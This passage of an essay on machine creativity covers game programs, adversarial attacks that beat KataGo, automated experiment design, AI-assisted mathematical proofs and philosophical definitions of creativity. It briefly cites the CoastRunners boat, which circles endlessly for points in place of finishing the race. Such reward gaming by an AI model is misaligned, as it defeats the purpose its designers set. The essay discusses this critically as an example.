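AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. According to Silver, it first discovered the joseki that people use, which are standard corner sequences refined by players over many centuries. Later in its 40 days of training, it dropped some of them in favour of variations that nobody knew, which top players now study. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had won every game against the leading professionals.

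The rediscovery is good evidence that the human sequences were sensible, since the program had never seen them. The program later abandoned some of them, but this is weaker evidence that they were bad, because a sequence can be slightly worse for a program that reads far ahead and still be a sound choice for a person.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's poker program Libratus defeated four top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Its surprising strategy was a type of bet that experts associated with bad players. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown explains that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and occasionally somewhat more. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100. Opponents with the second-best possible hand spent five minutes wondering whether Libratus had the best one or was bluffing. The professionals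 lost even though they received a record of all the program's hands every evening.

A simplified final round of betting shows why such an overbet can work. Suppose the pot is $100 and the opponent has a middling hand. The bettor has an unbeatable hand in 30 per cent of deals and a worthless one in the rest. An opponent who calls a bet of *B* dollars risks *B* to win 100 + *B*. If a share *f* of the bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when

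*f* × (100 + *B*) = (1 − *f*) × *B*, which gives *f* = *B* ÷ (100 + 2*B*).

When the bettor bluffs at this rate, the opponent gains nothing by calling instead of folding, so each bet earns the $100 pot on average. A larger bet allows more bluffs, so the bettor wins the pot more often.

| Bet | Bluffs for every ten strong hands | Share of bets that are bluffs | Average winnings per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
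| No bet | – | – | $30 |
| $50 | 3.3 | 25% | $40 |
| $100 | 5.0 | 33% | $45 |
| $1,000 | 9.1 | 48% | $57 |
| $10,000 | 9.9 | 50% | $60 |

The calculation assumes that the opponent never has the best hand. If the opponent sometimes does, a huge bet risks a huge loss to gain a few dollars. And if a player overbets only with strong hands, everyone will fold. Brown says the strategy works in the right situations and with the right balance of hands. Weak players go all in without either, and he thinks this is why good players ignored the overbet for so long. The overbet has since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

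Experts do not always adopt a strategy that works. In the board game Diplomacy, players control European powers before the First World War. Meta's program Diplodocus plays a version in which players may not talk to each other. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus played Germany as a naval power. This left Germany's western border open to France, but most players controlling France did not attack because a German fleet did not seem to threaten them. Zijlstra has adopted some of the program's ideas, such as pushing early for regions that are easy to defend. He suspects that its full German opening would improve his average result, but he still avoids it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

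### What Go players learned

Go has the best records for measuring such influence. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move with KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person. If KataGo's preferred move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 49 per cent, the player's move scores 100 − (52 − 49) = 97.

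They measured each game's novelty by how early a move produced a sequence never seen before in the database. Over time this move should come later, because the stock of known sequences keeps growing.

The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The first new move also began to come earlier. The table gives the researchers' estimates of average quality, in percentage points of winning chance, adjusted for differences between players and stages of the game. Zero is the average quality of familiar moves in the earlier period.

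| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than familiar ones but afterwards were almost as good. A gain of about half a point per move is small, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

Memorising the programs' moves can explain only part of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the older records, so that copied moves would no longer count as new, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

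The main study leaves open whether novelty caused the better play. The timing alone does not prove that the programs caused it either, but a natural experiment supports this explanation. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises the experiment, in which Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did. One weakness of the main study is that KataGo was used to rate the play and was also one of the programs players learned from. A player who has picked up its habits will score well even where those habits are no better than the alternatives.

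The effect on openings may have been smaller. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in how players open, along with a recent decline in the diversity of openings. The analysis concentrates on the first two moves, where there are few sensible choices, so it does not contradict a rise in novelty a few moves later. Brinkmann and colleagues report that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. Players may have left the old patterns and begun to converge on new ones.

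### Beating KataGo with bad moves

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a paper on teaching people the ideas in one of AlphaGo's successors, treats Move 37 as an example of knowledge that only the machine had. Experiments with the Go program KataGo show why it is risky to infer knowledge from strength. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others reported training a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it played badly enough that human amateurs could beat it.

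The method relies on one of the first rules a beginner learns, that a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The attacking program builds a small, secure group, lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones, and then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and the capture decides the game. A reasonably competent human player would notice the danger many moves earlier.

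An earlier attack by the same team depended on a technicality of the scoring rules used for computer Go, and many Go players dismissed it. The ring attack, by contrast, wins under any normal rules. It is also simple enough for people to use. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training, but newly trained attackers could still win. In 2024 Tom Tseng and others tested three defences: training on ring positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

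KataGo had evidently not learned a rule about capture that holds for groups of every shape, although it had played millions of games in which capture mattered. Strong players seldom build ring-shaped groups, so its training did little to teach it to judge them. Its opponent, which also lacked a broad understanding of Go, had found a weakness in one family of programs, and its moves were surprising and successful only because of that weakness.

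KataGo can badly misjudge a ring, but this probably has little effect on the results of Shin and colleagues. Professionals have little reason to build a ring in the first 60 moves, so the error should seldom affect KataGo's evaluation of their play.

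## Unforeseen experiments, algorithms and proofs

A game strategy may work only against a particular opponent, as KataGo's losses show. Experiments and proofs don't involve an opponent, and other people can establish that a surprising result is valid by building the experiment or checking the proof, even if they would never have thought of it.

### Experiments that looked like mistakes

In the mid-2010s Mario Krenn, a physicist in Vienna, wrote a program called Melvin that designs experiments with light. It combines crystals, mirrors and other parts at random, calculates what each arrangement would produce, and keeps those that give the requested result. Krenn wanted complicated entangled states of several photons, in which measurements on the photons agree in ways that separate properties of each photon cannot explain. One design seemed impossible to him, and he suspected a bug. Dharna and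 colleagues cite Krenn's work as a case in which researchers dismissed a machine's experiments as impossible and later validated them.

The design extended an idea that physicists had tried in a simpler form in the early 1990s. With two photons, it works like this:

1. Shine a laser through a special crystal. Now and then a laser photon splits into two photons, which leave along two separate paths.
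2. Put a second crystal behind the first, so that its two paths coincide exactly with the first crystal's paths.
3. Set up the crystals so that the first makes only pairs of horizontally polarised photons and the second makes only vertical pairs.
4. Make sure that nothing else about a pair, such as its timing, reveals which crystal it came from. The pair is then in a combination of both possibilities, "both horizontal" and "both vertical", and is therefore entangled, although neither crystal makes entangled pairs by itself.

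Krenn and his colleagues generalised this to more photons in 2017. Suppose there are four detectors, A to D, and four crystals. The first crystal sends its photon pairs to A and B, the second to C and D, the third to A and C, and the fourth to B and D. When the crystals produce two pairs in total, all four detectors can fire together only if the first two crystals each made a pair or the last two did. If nothing distinguishes these possibilities, they add up like waves. If each alone would make all four detectors fire together once per second, the two combined make this happen anywhere from zero to four times per second, depending on how the waves line up. Physicists have since built such arrangements, and in 2024 a group at Nanjing University used one to entangle photons that had never interacted.

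Krenn later turned to gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that reach the Earth from events such as black hole collisions. Existing detectors send laser light down two long arms and compare the returning beams. In a 2025 article in *Physical Review X*, Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari described a search through a vast range of other layouts. The search adjusted the properties of many possible mirrors, lasers and connections at once, and used a simulator to calculate how well each layout would separate a signal from noise. Many of the resulting layouts looked untidy and lacked the symmetry that physicists usually build in. One added a ring several kilometres long, in which the light circulates before it reaches the sensor. The physicists eventually connected the ring to a decades-old theoretical proposal for reducing quantum noise.

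According to their calculations, the best designs could let a detector pick up certain events in a volume of space up to 50 times larger. Nobody has built one, so the evidence is weaker than for the photon experiments. The simulator uses well-tested physics, but a search can also find errors in a simulator, as Feldt's braking programs did.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm for computer programs, like GenProg, but a language model writes the changes. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve puts selected programs from its archive into a prompt with their scores and asks the model for an edit. The evaluator scores the edited program, and if the score is good, AlphaEvolve can use the program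 in later prompts. Unlike GenProg's mutations, the model's edits can include new statements, and they are much more likely to make sense.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) explains that Volker Strassen found a more complicated procedure in 1969 that takes seven multiplications and 18 additions. The saving compounds for larger matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so Strassen's method can be applied at both levels, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex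 numbers.

AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for matrix multiplication procedures. The program's score depended on how few multiplications those procedures needed. Anyone can check such a procedure exactly by multiplying out the algebra and comparing the 16 entries of the product with the textbook formula.

The table shows what happens when each method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices. The number of multiplications grows as the matrix's width raised to the exponent shown.

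| Method | Multiplications, 4 by 4 | Exponent | Multiplications, 1,024 by 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 64 | 3 | 1,074 million |
| Strassen | 49 | 2.807 | 282 million |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.792 | 255 million |

AlphaEvolve therefore beat Strassen's 56-year-old count for this one size, but other methods were already better in some ways. Theorists had brought the exponent down to about 2.371 with methods that save work only on matrices too large to be practical. For arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, an earlier DeepMind program had reached 47 multiplications in 2022. Procedures from around 1970 multiply 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 46 multiplications, but they assume that *ab* equals *ba*. That is false when *a* and *b* are themselves matrices, so these procedures can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. Other researchers soon found a 48-multiplication version of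 AlphaEvolve's method that needs no complex numbers.

### Primitive sets

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do 4, 6 and 9. The mathematician Paul Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding 1/(*a* log *a*) for every member *a*, where log is the natural logarithm. The primes give a total of about 1.637. Erdős conjectured that no primitive set has a larger total, and Jared Lichtman later proved it.

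In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the highest possible total falls towards 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. Lichtman had also proved the best upper limit known before 2026, about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture by a method that came from the output of the language model GPT-5.4 Pro. Its co-authors include Lichtman and Terence Tao.

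Much of the earlier work, from Erdős's 1935 paper onwards, in effect broke a number down by removing its largest prime factor first, so that 12 always leads to 4, then 2, then 1. The new method instead divides the current number *n* at each step by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime. It picks each possible divisor with probability log *p* ÷ log *n*, where *p* is the prime. From 12, the possible divisors are 2, 4 and 3, and their probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

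| Route down from 12 | Largest prime first | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 2, 1 | 100% | 22% |
| 12, 4, 1 | – | 22% |
| 12, 3, 1 | – | 28% |
| 12, 6, 2, 1 | – | 17% |
| 12, 6, 3, 1 | – | 11% |

Each number on a route divides the one before it, so a route can contain at most one member of a primitive set. One version of the proof runs the random walk in reverse, starting at 1 and multiplying indefinitely. Alexeev and colleagues show that this walk visits a large number *n* with a probability very close to 1/(*n* log *n*). Adding these probabilities over a primitive set gives the average number of visits, which cannot exceed 1. The total that Erdős defined is therefore at most slightly more than 1, and the excess vanishes as the numbers grow. With the old rule, the same argument gives only an upper limit of 1.78, which was implicit in Erdős's paper.

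Lichtman had already shown that 1.78 is the true limit for a wider class of sets, which the old rule cannot be used to distinguish from primitive sets. This was a clue that the old rule was a poor starting point, but Alexeev and colleagues write that it helps explain the new walk's advantage only "in retrospect".

Both halves of the method drew on known ideas. Number theorists have used these logarithmic weights, the von Mangoldt function, for more than a century, and the paper describes its arguments as generalisations of a 1960s proof about collections of sets. Yet apparently no one had combined the two in 90 years. The combination gave a shorter proof of the conjecture about the primes, settled a second 1966 conjecture, and proved a revised form of another conjecture that specialists had seen as unifying the field. However, it does not recover the sharpest known version of one classical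 estimate, and it does not seem to work for a related problem in which the members need not be whole numbers.

GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of the main result in an autonomous run, and a similar run proved the second 1966 conjecture. People contributed more to the other results. For the new proof about the primes, for example, they supplied the modified walk and suggested the key estimates. The eight mathematicians wrote and reviewed the final proofs, sometimes starting from the model's versions. The company Math Inc. translated a version of the main proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

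### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. For five points the answer is seven pairs, but for large *n* nobody knows. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than *n*, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, it should stay below *n*^(1 + ε) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture.

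Erdős's own construction was a square grid. Moving one step across and two steps up covers a distance of √5, and there are eight such moves, counting all directions. If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of √5, each of these moves has length 1. Some other distances allow more than eight moves, as the table shows for points away from the grid's edge.

| Squared distance before shrinking | Points at that distance |
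|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 65 = 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |

Each new prime in the list that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the count. But the primes get larger, and the grid has to be wide enough for the moves to fit, so further doublings require more and more points. The number of pairs grows faster than *n*, but not by any fixed power of *n*.

To see the alternative, think of the point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, because it splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Every prime that splits offers a choice of factor, and these choices produce the doublings. The obvious way to get more of them is to use more primes. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and moved to ever richer number systems, in which one prime splits into more and more factors. Alon, Bloom and colleagues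 (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version:

1. Take a number system in which each number corresponds to a point in *f* different planes at once, and in which a fixed prime, such as 101, splits into *f* pairs of factors.
2. Combine the factors to form numbers whose distance from the centre is exactly 1. The choices multiply, so the count of these numbers grows exponentially with *f*.
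3. Collect all numbers with a certain fixed denominator whose points lie within a fixed distance of the centre in every plane.
4. Draw the points in only one of the planes. Adding a number from step 2 moves a point by exactly 1, and it moves it by 1 in all the hidden planes too, so the result is often another point in the collection.

The number of points also grows exponentially with *f*, which is why the conjecture fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each increase of 1 in *f* multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of partners per point by 2. Then *n* is 1,000^*f*, and each point has 2^*f* partners, which is about *n*^0.1. The number of pairs therefore grows like *n*^1.1, with an exponent that stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

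The remaining difficulty is that richer number systems could spread their points too thinly. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of number systems that avoid this.

The choices in the simplified proof give an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. According to Clubic's *Des chercheurs utilisent une IA d'OpenAI pour résoudre un célèbre problème*, Will Sawin of Princeton University put the gain above 1 at about 0.014. At that rate, each doubling of the number of points increases the pairs per point by about 1 per cent, and a tenfold increase takes about 10⁷¹ times as many points. Even a gain this small disproves the conjecture. The best upper limit, from 1984, is *n*^(4/3), so the true growth rate is still unknown.

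### Why people had missed it, and what they changed

The paper by Alon and colleagues includes a separate statement from each of its nine authors, none of whom belongs to OpenAI. Sawin describes a technical trap. Anyone generalising the grid would naturally pick one richer number system and take more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's old bound whichever system they choose, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited richness. He had thought of increasing the richness but found it daunting, because the construction can be set up in many ways and intuition helps little with the calculations.

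Mathematicians' belief in the conjecture also mattered. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks most people tried to prove it because Erdős was so confident of it. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, never thought of trying to disprove it. The model, by contrast, spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample, according to Arul Shankar. He says it moved quickly through many ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

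OpenAI staff asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang notes that checking was fairly easy because the simplified argument fits into a few pages. The model had generated the mathematics in one go, and people at OpenAI then improved the presentation using Codex, the company's programming tool. Clubic reports that no outside reviewer saw the model's raw output.

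The original proof was valid but more complicated than necessary. It used many splitting primes and carefully balanced their number against the sparseness of the points. After reading it, Sawin realised that one prime was enough. The model had also built its towers in steps of three, apparently to avoid "nuisances" with steps of two, but the nine mathematicians found steps of two slightly simpler. They call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle". As with the long EQU programs, the first working solution was not the simplest, but experts could simplify this one within days or weeks because it used concepts they already knew.

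Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports a November 2026 study in *PNAS* in which another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts. If that model had no access to the published proof, this would make it less likely that the result came from a single lucky run.

### A result inside another proof

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a paper by an unnamed internal model claiming that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. An October paper had claimed that methods can get arbitrarily close to 2.25, and the new one claimed that none can go below it. Many mathematicians had thought the exponent might be 2.

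The argument links matrices to the task of checking whether a list contains any repeated item. According to Kasanmascheff, the paper argues that an exponent below 9/4 would let a designer compress many such checking circuits into a single circuit smaller than a proven minimum, which is a contradiction.

That minimum may be the more important discovery. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a news report from the following day, described it as already known, but two theorists, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, noticed that it was new. *New Scientist* reported their finding on 4 December, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* summarises it. The model's proof implies that a circuit of ordinary logic gates needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates to check a list of size *n*, where *a* is a positive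 constant. For comparable problems, researchers had previously proved only minimums that grow in proportion to *n*. Williams compares the area to a black hole for research since the early 1970s.

Circuit minimums are relevant to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) quotes Zamir as saying that if the chance of settling the question one day was 1 per cent before, it may now be 5 per cent.

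OpenAI had not presented the circuit result as a discovery, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there noticed it before publication. The result surprised two readers who knew what the field had failed to prove.

The result still needs confirmation. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof for a narrower version of the matrix theorem, which excludes division, and Fakti.bg reports that nobody has fully verified the circuit minimum in this way. A separate paper on it appeared on 4 December but had not been peer-reviewed. Another mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, claims that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result.

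Zamir calls the text long and hard to follow, a complaint also made about other recent machine proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't help them understand it, and according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not correspond to the written paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem.

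### Known tools, chosen problems and missing failures

A common objection is that these models only carry known techniques from one field to another. According to an article reposted on SoylentNews (2026), the unit-distance proof combined existing ideas cleverly but introduced no new technique. Bloom partly agrees. He sees the construction as a natural, though far from trivial, extension of Erdős's grid, and he expects some geometers to be disappointed that it brings no new geometric tools.

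Gowers suggests judging such a proof by the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. The first hint here would be "look for a counterexample". This could count as only one bit because it answers a yes-or-no question, but Gowers thinks it should count for more because almost nobody expected the conjecture to be false. In terms of surprisal, an expert who thought the conjecture had a 1 per cent chance of being false would gain 6.6 bits from the hint. Even so, Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and shorter than for the best human work on a related problem about distances.

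Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample in about the same time. But someone would first have had to bring them together and persuade them to look, and nobody had a reason to. Tsimerman's failed attempt also suggests that knowing where to look was not enough. The objection is right about the ingredients but understates how hard it was to find the combination.

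Wood also points out that the model's paper did not properly cite earlier work with closely related ideas. If a person omitted such references, readers would assume that they had not known the work. A language model has probably trained on it, so readers cannot tell whether the model rediscovered the ideas or borrowed them. Sometimes a model borrows the entire answer. According to Clubic, an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had found solutions that were already in print. Nobody has reported an earlier solution to the unit-distance problem, which many specialists had followed for decades.

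People also chose the questions. Litt observes that the best autonomous results have come from giving models entire lists of problems, some of which they solve, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. Erdős's problems suit such lists because they are short, precise and easy to recognise as solved. Solving them is little evidence of whether a model could have thought of a question worth asking.

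Readers of these lists also need to know about failures. Wood points out that a successful proof doesn't show how often a model claimed to have a proof and was wrong. In the largest release so far, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published claimed solutions to 372 open problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had given its agents about 4,000, which makes the success rate about 9 per cent. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, though they consider repairs normal at this level.

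The same release casts doubt on one early interpretation of the unit-distance result. Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs. In July, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) had described one such proof, for a well-known problem about networks. Noga Alon found the proof surprisingly short. If most of the October proofs hold up, the models' advantage is not confined to counterexamples. Judging the size of that advantage would also require knowing about the unsuccessful attempts, and OpenAI did not disclose which of the 4,000 problems its agents failed to solve.

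## Whether a surprising solution is a creative one

Mathematicians can check that a machine's proof is correct without deciding whether finding it was creative. Whether it was creative depends on what creativity is, and people began arguing about whether a machine could be creative about a century before the first electronic computers.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never completed. Ada Lovelace translated a French article about it and added long notes of her own. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers and wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. But she also expected it to influence science indirectly, because preparing problems for the engine would show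 them in a new light.

People have since turned her remark into a general argument against creative machines:

1. A machine does only what its programmers know how to order it to do.
2. Whatever they know how to order, they have already thought of.
3. To originate something is to produce what nobody supplied.
4. So a machine cannot originate anything.

The first premise could be about the search procedure or about its result. Feldt knew how to order a computer to test, select and alter braking programs, but he did not know how to write the programs it produced. If the premise is about the procedure, it is true of every learned system, but the second premise is then false, because someone can know the procedure without having thought of the result. If the first premise is about the result, it is false. The argument works for a machine that follows written steps, which is the kind Lovelace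 was describing.

Turing (1950) answered two variants of the objection in his paper on whether machines can think. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain his own original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated properly what to expect. He might assume the voltage was the same in two places, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result of the experiment. He thought people denied that machines could surprise us because they imagined that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

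This refutes the claim that machines never surprise us, but a wrong guess about a voltage does not show that a machine has originated anything. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls Turing's switch from originating to surprising peculiar, and describes his writing on learning machines as more promising. There he proposed to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, where the disturbance dies away if the pile is small but keeps growing if it is large enough. Turing wondered whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this sense, so that one idea led to many more. This comparison addresses Lovelace's point more closely than surprise does, though he admitted that it was not a convincing argument.

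Turing also expected a critic to say that his surprises came from a creative mental act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that being surprised takes as much of a creative act whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine. This is a fair reply to anyone who discounts only the surprises that machines produce. But his example of the book weakens it, because a reader surprised by a novel credits its author. We therefore cannot tell from surprise alone who or what deserves the credit.

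### Original and effective

The standard definition in psychology is that something is creative if it is both original and effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains that something is original enough if it is new to its maker. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because Newton did not copy it.

AlphaGo's Move 37, the six-legged robot's elbow gait and the CoastRunners boat's endless circling all seem original in this sense. No one had supplied them, and Move 37 looked very unlikely judging by the human games AlphaGo had learned from. The move also seems to have been effective, since AlphaGo won the game, though it is hard to judge a single move. The elbow gait moved the robot without using its feet, as its place in the map required. The circling was very effective for scoring points but useless for finishing a race. One therefore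 cannot apply the standard definition to an exploit without specifying what the exploit is supposed to be effective for.

Philosophers have met a similar problem in cases of immoral creativity, such as creative accounting that cheats investors. Paisley Livingston proposes that a creative product need only be an effective means to its intended end, whether or not that end is good. Berys Gaut says a creative product must be good of its kind, so a new method of torture can be creative if it is good as a method of torture.

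Creative accounting closely resembles an exploit because it can follow the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. People call it creative without approving of it, so missing the rule-maker's purpose does not by itself stop the boat's solution from being creative. But the accountant has a purpose of his own, while the boat's "intended end" could be either the race its designers had in mind or the score that training increased. Livingston's proposal would count the solution as creative only if the intended end is the score.

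Alison Hills and Alexander Bird avoid the problem by dropping value from the definition. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to be good for torture, and argue that it could still be creative if its maker produced it in the right way. By this reasoning, whether circling the lagoon was creative would depend only on how it came about, even if it had no value to anyone.

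### Surprise as a separate requirement

Margaret Boden, a philosopher who wrote extensively about computers and creativity, defined creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished three ways of producing them:

- **Combinational creativity** puts old ideas together in a new way, as when someone adds wings to a horse and gets Pegasus.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds something new within an existing set of rules, which she called a conceptual space. Her example is the long string of adjectives with which Dickens describes Scrooge. English grammar already allowed it.
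- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules themselves. Schoenberg did this when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music should begin and end in the same key.

Move 37 was legal, so it was exploratory with respect to the rules of Go. To players who had learned to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line, it looked more like a change of rules. The elbow gait can also be seen both ways. Its 36 numbers were within the search range from the beginning, but the researchers had thought that a gait that didn't use the feet was impossible. The circling boat used ordinary steering commands and ignored only the convention that players try to complete the race, which nobody had put into the reward.

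Each of the three programs searched a fixed space that was larger than the one people had in mind. None of them changed its own rules, so "transformational" describes the effect of their results on observers better than it describes the search. Exploring a fixed space can still be creative, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marta Halina's argument that AlphaGo meets all three of Boden's conditions. Halina compares AlphaGo's simulated lines of play to the way people imagine scenarios, although she grants that the ability is confined to one domain.

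The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's 2012 definition of creativity borrows from the United States Patent Office, which requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious. He gives originality, utility and surprise each a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies them, so the product is zero if any one of them is zero. The values in the table are invented.

| Solution | Originality | Utility | Surprise | Creativity |
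|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Elbow gait, as a way to move without feet | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Circling boat, as a way to score | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Circling boat, as a way to race | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Slightly faster version of an ordinary gait | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The small routine improvement in the last row is new and useful, so it satisfies the standard definition, but few people would call it creative. Adding surprise as a criterion excludes it. The two rows for the boat show that this criterion does not settle the question of purpose.

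Surprise also depends on the observer. If the robot researchers repeated their search and it found the elbow gait again, they would expect it, and the product would fall almost to zero even though the search had done the same work. One remedy is to measure surprise against what experts knew before the first discovery, so that the product doesn't fall as people get used to a result. Patent law similarly judges obviousness by what a skilled person would have known at the time.

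### Agency, luck and praise

Gaut imagines someone who accidentally knocks over some paints in a studio. The paints spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. The picture satisfies the standard definition, but Gaut denies that the person was creative, because it came about purely by luck. He concludes that creativity requires an agent who acts intentionally.

Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity* (2018), also argue that a product counts as creative only if the right kind of process led to it. They point out that "this sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense. The argument from praise, to which they and others appeal, can be applied to machines like this:

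1. To call someone creative is to praise them.
2. Praise is appropriate only for those who are responsible for what they do.
3. Present learned systems are not responsible for what they do.
4. So present learned systems are not creative.

Someone who accepts this may want to credit the programmers. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) object in their preprint *Creativity Reconsidered* that programmers often have no idea what their system will produce and so cannot have intended it. This rules out credit for the idea itself, but not for other contributions. The robot researchers deserve credit for a search that preserves slow, odd gaits long enough to improve them, though not for conceiving a gait they thought impossible.

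Other philosophers question whether intention is the only alternative to luck. Peter Langland-Hassan compares a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. The notes harmonise when someone strums it, and this is no accident even though the guitar has no intentions. Pearson and colleagues think this is partly right but not enough, because a tuned system could keep producing the same thing. They define creativity as an ability. The system must be organised so that it has produced something new and valuable and could do so again, in a way that is not merely random. Intention is then one sign of this ability among several, including repeated success and adapting to obstacles. They also replace praise with approval, which does not require the system to be responsible.

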